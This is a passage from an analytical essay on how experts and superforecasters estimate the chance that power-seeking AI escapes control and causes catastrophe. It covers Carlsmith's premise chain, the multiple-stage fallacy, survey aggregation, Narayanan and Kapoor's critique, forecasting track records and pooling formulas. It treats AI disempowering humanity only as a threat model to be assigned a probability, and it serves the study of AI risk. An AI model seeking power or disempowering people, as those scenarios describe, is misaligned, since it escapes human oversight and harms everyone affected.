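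The entries also show how each person's estimate would change if a premise came true. Wallace's total is about a third of Carlsmith's, but only because Wallace doubts that such AI will be feasible by 2070. If it becomes feasible, Carlsmith's entries imply a 7.9% chance of catastrophe and Wallace's imply about 17%, or 16% if Wallace's missing answer is set at Carlsmith's 95%. A government that ranked its advisers by their totals would think Wallace the less worried of the two and miss that Wallace's estimate would be the higher one if the technology became feasible.

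The superforecasters' entries for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their entries for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. They are more confident than Carlsmith that people will have reason to build dangerous systems and trouble making them safe, but they doubt the result would be a disaster on this scale. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, who expected very capable AI and little risk of extinction, had a similar view.

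Carlsmith considers the sixth premise largely an ethical question, because it depends on how good a future run by AI systems would be. Decision-makers can use their own answer to an ethical question instead of the forecasters'. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with Carlsmith's 95% would raise their overall estimate from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of their disagreement with Carlsmith is about facts.

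### The multiple-stage fallacy

A common objection is that any claim looks improbable once it is split into enough steps. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, and the resulting underestimates compound. If someone assigns 80% instead of 95% to each of six premises, the product falls from 74% to 26%.

People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate a later one. The estimate for the fifth premise assumes that AI systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, developers have missed or ignored warnings, and the usual safeguards have failed at least once. A reviewer who pictures today's institutions responding to the next failure will probably give too low a probability.

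Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about AI, raises both problems in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares used Carlsmith's own three-premise version of the argument, for which Carlsmith's probabilities also multiply to about 5%, and assigned the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. Soares thought even this was probably too low, partly because of the fallacy and partly because some catastrophes would not satisfy every premise. For example, someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to deploy. The product covers only one route to catastrophe, so it can't be higher than the total risk from AI and may be well below it.

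If each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, the product is the probability that all the premises are true, however many there are. Estimating the total directly risks the conjunction fallacy, a common error in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. An organiser can ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate any difference.

Good Judgment did this, and the superforecasters' direct estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians. This fits the objection, although part of the difference may be an artefact, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. Kokotajlo's stated total of 65% was also higher than the product of the entries, which was 44%. But a fivefold correction would still leave the superforecasters' estimate far from Soares's.

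Another check is to start from what must go right, as Soares and the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration prefer to do. Suppose an expert has used Carlsmith's premises to reach a 5% chance of catastrophe. The same expert then lists four things that must all go right for humanity to avoid catastrophe and gives each a 70% chance, which multiplies to a 24% chance of avoiding it. The two totals should add up to 100%, but their sum is only 29%. The expert has given some steps too low a probability, left out some routes to catastrophe, or listed as necessary something that isn't.

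### What uncertainty does to a product

So far each premise has had a single probability. But someone may think that the right probability depends on a fact they don't yet know, such as whether a new safety technique works. Suppose there are two premises, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the two are independent, there are four equally likely cases:

| First premise | Second premise | Product |
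|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The mean of the four products is 0.25 and the median is 0.09. Most of the products fall below the mean because a single low probability makes a product low.

Now suppose the same unknown fact determines both probabilities, so that they are either both 0.1 or both 0.9. The product is then 0.01 or 0.81, and its mean is 0.41. The general rule is

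mean of XY = mean of X × mean of Y + covariance of X and Y

where covariance measures how far the two move together. In this example it is 0.16, and 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

The same arithmetic explains how the multiple-stage fallacy works. The first premise should start with a probability of 0.5. If it turns out to be true, the high-risk case is probably the real one, so the probability of the second premise rises to 0.82, and the probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Someone who forgets this adjustment multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and gets 0.25. With six such premises, the same mistake gives 1 in 64 instead of more than 1 in 4.

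### The attempt to "dissolve" AI risk

Alex Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) uses the difference between the mean and the typical case to argue that the danger is probably much lower than most people worried about AI believe. Bates entered the essay in a contest that the Future Fund, a grant-maker, held to test its own estimates. The essay adapts a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used in 2018 to examine why we see no sign of alien civilisations.

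Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's chain of premises that assumed human-level AI would be invented. Multiplying the typical answers gave an 18.7% chance that AI would escape control and cause a catastrophe. Their direct estimate was 23.2%, so breaking the estimate into premises made only a modest difference in this survey.

A computer then generated 5,000 simulated forecasts. For each forecast, it randomly picked one respondent's answer for each question and multiplied the answers together. Just over half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates summarised the results with the geometric mean of their odds, which gave 1.6%.

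One low answer can pull down the whole product. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. But 1.6% is too low to use as the probability of catastrophe if about one imaginary world in twenty has a risk of at least 50%, because those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points.

Critics replied that a person choosing what to do needs the ordinary mean. In the example with two independent premises, a ticket that pays $100 if both come true is worth $25 on average, although its value would be only $9 in the median case. Expected utility theory, which ranks options by their average value, generalises this. Suppose the decision-maker gives weight wᵢ to a world where catastrophe has probability pᵢ, and that catastrophe is worth C and survival S. The expected utility is

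Σ wᵢ [pᵢC + (1 − pᵢ)S] = p̄C + (1 − p̄)S

where p̄ is the weighted mean of the probabilities. Two distributions with the same mean give the same expected utility, however different their medians.

The ordinary mean of the imaginary forecasts was 9.65%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. Random sampling did not lower the mean, because when premises are sampled independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, apart from chance variation. Averaging the answers differently lowered the estimate from 18.7% to 9.65%, and switching averages again lowered it to 1.6%. The geometric mean of odds has some merit for combining forecasts from different people, but how one person should average over worlds they might be in is a separate question.

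The method also assumes that a respondent's answers to different questions are independent. The computer drew each answer separately, so it could combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about recovery. Real respondents may be optimistic or pessimistic throughout, and Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Keeping each respondent's answers together raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Dropping the lowest tenth of the answers raised it to about 7%, so a few very low answers had a large influence.

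Bates has a better case for looking at the whole distribution when the decision-maker can find out more before acting. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 and that a precaution costing 15 would prevent it. With the four products in the table above, the mean loss without the precaution is 25, so someone who must choose now should pay the 15. If they could first learn which of the four cases they were in, they would pay only in the worst one. Their average cost, including losses from catastrophes, would fall from 15 to 8.5, so the information is worth up to 6.5. If the probability of catastrophe were 25% in every case, the information would have no value. Bates therefore recommends spending more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and this advice holds despite the criticism of the 1.6% figure.

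The survey also suggests which premise to examine. The 14 respondents who called themselves at least marginal experts gave a 76% chance that a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity, compared with 57% for all respondents. Bates says this gap accounts for almost all of the difference between the two groups' products, 29.6% and 18.7%. On a logarithmic scale it accounts for a little over 60%, still more than any other premise.

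### Risk under slow and rapid progress

A much simpler breakdown has only two parts: how fast AI will progress, and how dangerous it will be at a given pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, conducted in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate assuming that progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and another assuming that it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

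| Median expert estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Take two people who accept the figures for 2100 but disagree about pace. One thinks rapid progress is 10% likely and the other thinks it is 60% likely. If all other progress counts as slow, their overall estimates are

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

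0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

Even if one person were certain of slow progress and another of rapid progress, their estimates would differ only fivefold. Adding a moderate scenario would not widen the gap if its risk fell between the other two. Disagreement about the pace of progress up to 2030 therefore can't explain a hundredfold gap between people who accept these figures. A gap that large requires disagreement about how dangerous a given pace is. People who expect rapid progress may also think it more dangerous than others do, but then their belief about the danger would explain most of the gap.

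Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates show the same pattern. Soares's total of 77% is about 15 times Carlsmith's original total. Soares gives an 85% probability that the technology will be feasible by 2070 and Carlsmith gives 65%, but that difference accounts for a factor of only 1.3.

Answers to another question in the ninth survey suggest that people disagree about how far a disaster would spread. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters have usually been less worried than experts about extinction, but that doesn't seem to reflect a general optimism about AI, given their higher estimate here. In their written reasons for the catastrophe estimates, some panellists said that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity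 had died, while others were less confident of this. Both sides largely agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt.

### Separating pace from effects in economic forecasts

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreement about AI's economic effects comes mainly from disagreement about how fast AI capabilities will improve. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of experts' disagreement comes from this source. Economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and others forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. They gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast each economic outcome both overall and under particular scenarios.

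The method, variance decomposition, splits the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into parts that add up exactly to the total. If you repeatedly pick a forecaster at random, then a scenario according to that person's probabilities, then an outcome from their forecast for that scenario, the outcomes vary for four reasons: forecasters are unsure what will happen at a given pace, they disagree about what will happen at that pace, they are unsure what the pace will be, and they disagree about the pace.

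Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects economic growth of 8% a year if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Each is also somewhat unsure of the growth rate within each scenario. Disagreement about pace accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth at a given pace for 3%. Each forecaster's own uncertainty about pace accounts for 78%, and their remaining uncertainty for 8%. The example shows that the method can identify pace as the main source of variance when it is.

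The real experts' forecasts gave the opposite result. The table combines economists with the experts from AI companies and policy organisations.

| Share of variance in forecasts for 2050 | Economic growth | Share of adults in the labour force | Share of wealth held by the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty at a given pace | 69.1% | 44.7% | 79.2% |
| Disagreement at a given pace | 26.3% | 51.5% | 18.7% |
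| Own uncertainty about pace | 4.2% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| Disagreement about pace | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about how much the economy will grow at a given pace of AI progress contributes almost 90 times as much to the spread of growth forecasts as disagreement about the pace itself. One reason is that most experts don't expect the pace to change growth very much. Their median forecast for 2050 was 2.4% under slow progress and 4% under rapid progress, while the standard deviation of all the forecasts was about 2.2 percentage points. Experts also gave very different forecasts for the same scenario. Under rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 3.1% or less and another quarter expected 10% or more.

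The study gives strong evidence against Cunningham's explanation for progress up to 2030, but the category of "effects" is broad. Karger and colleagues combined slow and moderate progress into one case, so a dispute about which of those two will happen counts as a dispute about effects. So does any dispute about how AI will develop between 2030 and 2050. Of the 26.3% for growth, 19.5 points come from the combined slow and moderate case, partly because experts think it more likely than rapid progress. In the abstract, they attribute the disagreement to beliefs about "highly capable AI systems", but much of it concerns less capable systems or the economy in general.

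The forecasts are about growth, jobs and wealth, so they can't show why people disagree about extinction, though they point in the same direction as the catastrophe estimates. If a funder has already paid for many forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, a study of what happens afterward would probably explain more of its advisers' disagreement than another forecast would.

### Uncertain individuals and divided panels

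The decomposition also separates each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people. In the forecasts of growth in 2050, the experts' own uncertainty makes up about 73% of the variance and disagreement between them about 27%. The split depends on the question. Across the first three surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within individual forecasters and 51% from disagreement between them.

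Experts can disagree widely. On one question, the quarter with the highest estimates expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the quarter with the lowest expected less than 10%. A government that consulted only one expert would miss this disagreement, even if that expert gave an honest range. Looking only at the spread of best guesses would leave out the experts' own doubts.

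The 49% is probably too low, because it relies on the ranges experts give, and people's ranges tend to be too narrow. If every range should be one and a half times as wide, the variance within individuals would be 2.25 times as large. Its share of the total would rise from 49% to 68%, even though the disagreement between experts would not change.

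## Judging how far the estimates can be trusted

Widening the experts' ranges corrects one known error, but it assumes that their best guesses deserve some trust. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think that estimates of extinction risk deserve very little trust. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not act on these estimates. They don't object to such forecasts as research, or to companies using them privately.

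### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it. An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's accident risk with past data on similar drivers, who form a "reference class". Changing which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only about 20%. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented but would still have resembled failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced changes of currency. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control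 of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists can estimate how often such impacts occur by extrapolating from records of thousands of small ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain, but this requires much shakier assumptions and doesn't cover loss of control.

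Even plentiful data may not make an estimate much more reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular pattern. Extending that pattern to the death of all of humanity gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the death tolls in the data span three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends them by another seven. If the plotted line curved down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

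Without past cases or a theory to work from, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly stories, such as one in which an AI cools the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor are not reassured by a forecaster's good record on other questions either, because we would not prepare for aliens to land within a year just because the person predicting it had called several elections correctly.

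They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, where worry about AI is common. Forecasters of extinction can't discover such a bias from past results, as election forecasters who favoured incumbents would after a few elections.

Their last argument is about political legitimacy. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the open release of AI models would definitely burden the people and companies that use them. It would owe them an explanation, and citing the median expert's estimate of 3% would not be enough unless the experts could explain that number.

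This argument requires only that the estimates can't be justified to the people whom restrictions would burden, so it can apply even if the estimates are right. But it can also be used against AI companies, since the people whom a dangerous system would harm have not agreed to the risk. Because Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, they do not examine why forecasters might underestimate the danger.

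### Can anyone detect an exaggerated small risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor support their suspicion by comparing two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports that probability, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that F's average score beats G's.

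G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the logarithmic score and about ε³/3, or 0.0000003, under the Brier score. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than this, with a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). F's advantage can be detected only when that standard deviation is well below it. The number of forecasts needed therefore grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, that is about a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

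The result depends on F and G forecasting different events, because one may get easier questions or see more unlikely events happen. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and both kinds of luck cancel out on all the others. About a hundred thousand questions would then be enough under either scoring rule, or roughly a thousand if every question was about an event that rare. That would be a very large project, but it would be possible.

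The dispute over AI also involves much larger differences than the one between F and G. At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Suppose the two groups had given these same probabilities to each of twenty independent events, and none of them happened. The chance of that result would be 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, on the concerned group's estimate and 0.9988²⁰, or 97.6%, on the sceptics', so the evidence would favour the sceptics by about 85 to 1. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of an unresolvable dispute, one forecaster says 1% and another says one in a million. If about 300 comparable events failed to happen, the evidence would favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

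The main obstacle to judging the estimates in this dispute is the lack of comparable events. The rarity of extinction matters much less. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be a single result, and it would favour an extinction estimate of 0.12% over one of 20% by only 1.25 to 1. Smaller AI disasters are the obvious substitute, but experts and superforecasters give them similar probabilities, so observing them would do little to show which group is right about extinction.

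An unsure forecaster gets the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider possible. If they think the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the best report is 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the score encourages forecasters to exaggerate, because its infinite penalty for a wrong answer of zero gives an unsure forecaster reason to report the higher end of their range. But in this example, reporting 10% would have a worse expected score than reporting 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that the score rewards the mean, but suggest that the median, here 0.1%, may be closer to what we mean by someone's true belief. For a decision-maker, though, the mean is the right number, for the same reason that it was the right summary of Bates's simulated forecasts.

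### What follows if the estimates are unreliable

A common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that refusing to estimate a risk doesn't remove the need for an estimate. A government that declines to name a probability still has to license AI companies or leave them alone, and either choice makes sense only at some probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves compare probabilities. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which means that one probability is larger than another. They also say that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high for someone who calls herself an optimist, which implies that their own limit for optimism is around 0.015%.

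The reply is weaker against the argument from legitimacy. A jury may acquit a defendant it thinks is quite likely guilty because the proof is insufficient. Similarly, a government could refuse to ban open models without believing that the risk is low. But this argument holds only if the burden of proof belongs where Narayanan and Kapoor put it, which forecasts can't establish.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a different objection, that if the size of the risk is unknown, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit many estimates and would help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

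Known biases can make estimates too high or too low. titotal imagines a man called Ed who is asked about the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Many people who give 5% for extinction from AI may be doing what Ed did. But people also tend to assume that the future will be like the present, which makes them underestimate disasters. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also produce too low a number. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, after assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages.

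titotal concludes that the estimates are too uncertain to be informative. That is a reasonable view of any single number, but it doesn't tell a government which way to correct one. Someone who distrusts an estimate of 3% because it might be a hundred times too high should also ask how likely it is to be ten times too low.

Defenders of forecasting also value numbers because they make people accountable. Two officials can both call a risk "serious" and never discover that one means 1% and the other 30%. Numbers can also be misunderstood, as the reaction to Khan's 15% shows. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. The two would like forecasters to publish their evidence and methods, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. They also think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful to governments,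 because forecasters can build a track record on them. Narayanan co-wrote the paper by Murphy and colleagues on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects such forecasts.

### The tournament's record

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. Several were about AI, including its scores on MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). AI scored higher on all three tests than most participants had expected. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

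| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four questions are far from independent tests, because someone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would have been wrong about all four. Each question favours the experts by between two and four to one, and the combined evidence is probably closer to that than to the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent tests would give.

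The experts did not keep this advantage on other topics. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

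Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who gives the tournament's numbers any weight should prefer the superforecasters' estimates, because earlier research found that specialists forecast less well. The resolved questions don't support that preference, and the ones on AI slightly favor the specialists. Specialists did expect too much progress in climate technology, which fits the suspicion that they overestimate their own field, but in AI even the specialists expected too little.

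Participants forecast much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individually they did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions suited such rules, since they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such a rule can't be applied to extinction, where "no change" means survival.

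The institute also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, each person's accuracy score depends a lot on luck, which could hide a modest relationship. Still, these results don't support the claim that better forecasters are more worried about the long run, or less.

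A survey of mostly worried people gave a similar result. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance of something extremely bad, such as human extinction, resulting from machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecasts of AI test scores were mostly close, according to a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For example, their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%.

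The respondents did worse on effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and it did. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

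### Forecasts that events overtook in 2026

In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one. These are seven famous problems in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and only one had been solved. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians:

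| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | not stated |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Experts with low estimates argued that mathematicians had solved only one of the problems in 25 years, and that the current kind of AI could apply known techniques but not invent the ideas these problems needed.

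Fourteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Two independent groups of specialists in proof-checking software confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). OpenAI had already released a solution to another prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in September, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

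The panel's question may take time to resolve. Under the rules that Murphy and colleagues published, the Clay Institute must first report that AI, or people with substantial AI help, found a solution. A majority of five mathematicians on a panel must then agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. The institute's president called the Riemann proof historic, but the institute has not decided whether to award the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

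That distinction affects how to read the 10%, because some of the low answers may reflect how experts read the rules rather than what they think about AI. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many experts with low estimates gave this as a reason why 2027 and even 2030 were almost impossible. But the published rules require a report of a solution and do not mention an award.

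The panel's forecasts of time horizons went out of date even faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's 80% time horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. When the panel's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) points out that more than seven months of the year remained.

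Extending the trend since 2023 would have given a higher forecast than the median expert's 3.4 hours. METR estimates a doubling time of about 129 days over that period, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), and finds that horizons at 50% and 80% success grow similarly. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would reach about 5.9 hours by the end of December. The median expert's forecast implied a slowdown to one doubling every seven months.

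It may never be clear exactly how far off the panel was, because the best models have become too capable for METR's tasks. A milestone that seemed easy to check when forecasters answered can become impossible to check before the deadline. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and as of October it had published no 80% figure for newer leading models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

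Specialists who follow AI full time were also surprised. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from early 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

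Some forecasts instead overestimated progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares well-known projections with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, and at OpenAI the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied. Forecasters may underestimate how quickly AI will master tasks with a clear right answer and, at the same time, overestimate how quickly that will change ordinary work.

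### What the misses imply about 2100

A single surprise proves little, since one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. But the forecasts in the tournament, on the prize problems and on the time horizons all underestimated how fast AI would improve at tests and mathematics. Anyone who relied on these groups' forecasts of AI capabilities should now expect faster progress than the groups predicted. The panellists who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 also raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-level scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

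Faster progress raises the estimates for 2100, but not by much on its own. The panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. Suppose someone accepts these medians and raises their probability of rapid progress from 10% to 40% because of what happened in 2026. If all other progress counts as slow, their estimate of catastrophe rises from 2.8% to 5.2%. The misses give no direct evidence about the 2% and the 10%, which depend on how people and institutions would respond to powerful AI.

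A forecasting error can also affect a risk estimate less directly. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that an estimate should allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong, and that this chance often matters more than anything else when the disaster is very unlikely. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by mid-2025 has some reason to doubt their understanding of AI. Suppose they now think there is a 10% chance that their whole approach is mistaken, in which case the risk of extinction would be 5%. Their estimate rises from 0.38% to 0.84% (0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 5%).

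The same humility barely changes a high estimate. If someone at 20% sees a 10% chance that the superforecasters' 0.38% is right instead, their estimate falls to 18%. Doubt about one's own reasoning therefore raises very low estimates proportionally more than it lowers high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly object that the 5% in the superforecaster's calculation is itself a guess, and that choosing 1% would have given 0.44%. The calculation shows why an estimate far below 1% requires great confidence in the reasoning behind it, but not what the correct estimate is.

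More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Either result will be evidence about the pace of AI progress, but it won't settle the two groups' disagreement about how dangerous that pace is.

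## Combining estimates that disagree

At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. Nothing since then has shown which group is closer to the truth. A minister who wants one probability for a cost-benefit calculation can pool these medians with a formula, but the two most common formulas give results that differ by a factor of six.

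### The main formulas

The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, 0.12% and 20% average to 10.1%.

The geometric mean of odds averages the logarithms of the odds. With equal weights, the analyst multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result o back into a probability, o/(1 + o). The two groups' odds are 0.0012 and 0.25, so their geometric mean is 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%.

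The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. For two numbers it is the same as the average, so it is only useful when the analyst has everyone's individual answers. Even then, it is unstable if the panel is split. If eleven people say 0.12% and ten say 20%, the median is 0.12%. Replacing one of the eleven with someone who says 20% raises the median to 20%.

Extremising is a correction that an analyst applies after pooling. It pushes the pooled probability away from one half by raising the pooled odds to a power γ greater than 1. A more careful version pushes it away from the probability that the forecasters started with, their prior. If the prior odds are o₀, the corrected odds are

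o₀ × (o/o₀)^γ

With γ at 1.73, a value that theoretical work suggests for large groups, the results are very different:

| Formula | Result for 0.12% and 20% |
|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised away from 50% | 0.09% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised away from 1% | 2.5% |

Extremising away from 50% gives a number below the sceptics' median. That result would make sense only if both groups had started at even odds and had each found separate evidence against catastrophe.

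### How much one low answer should count

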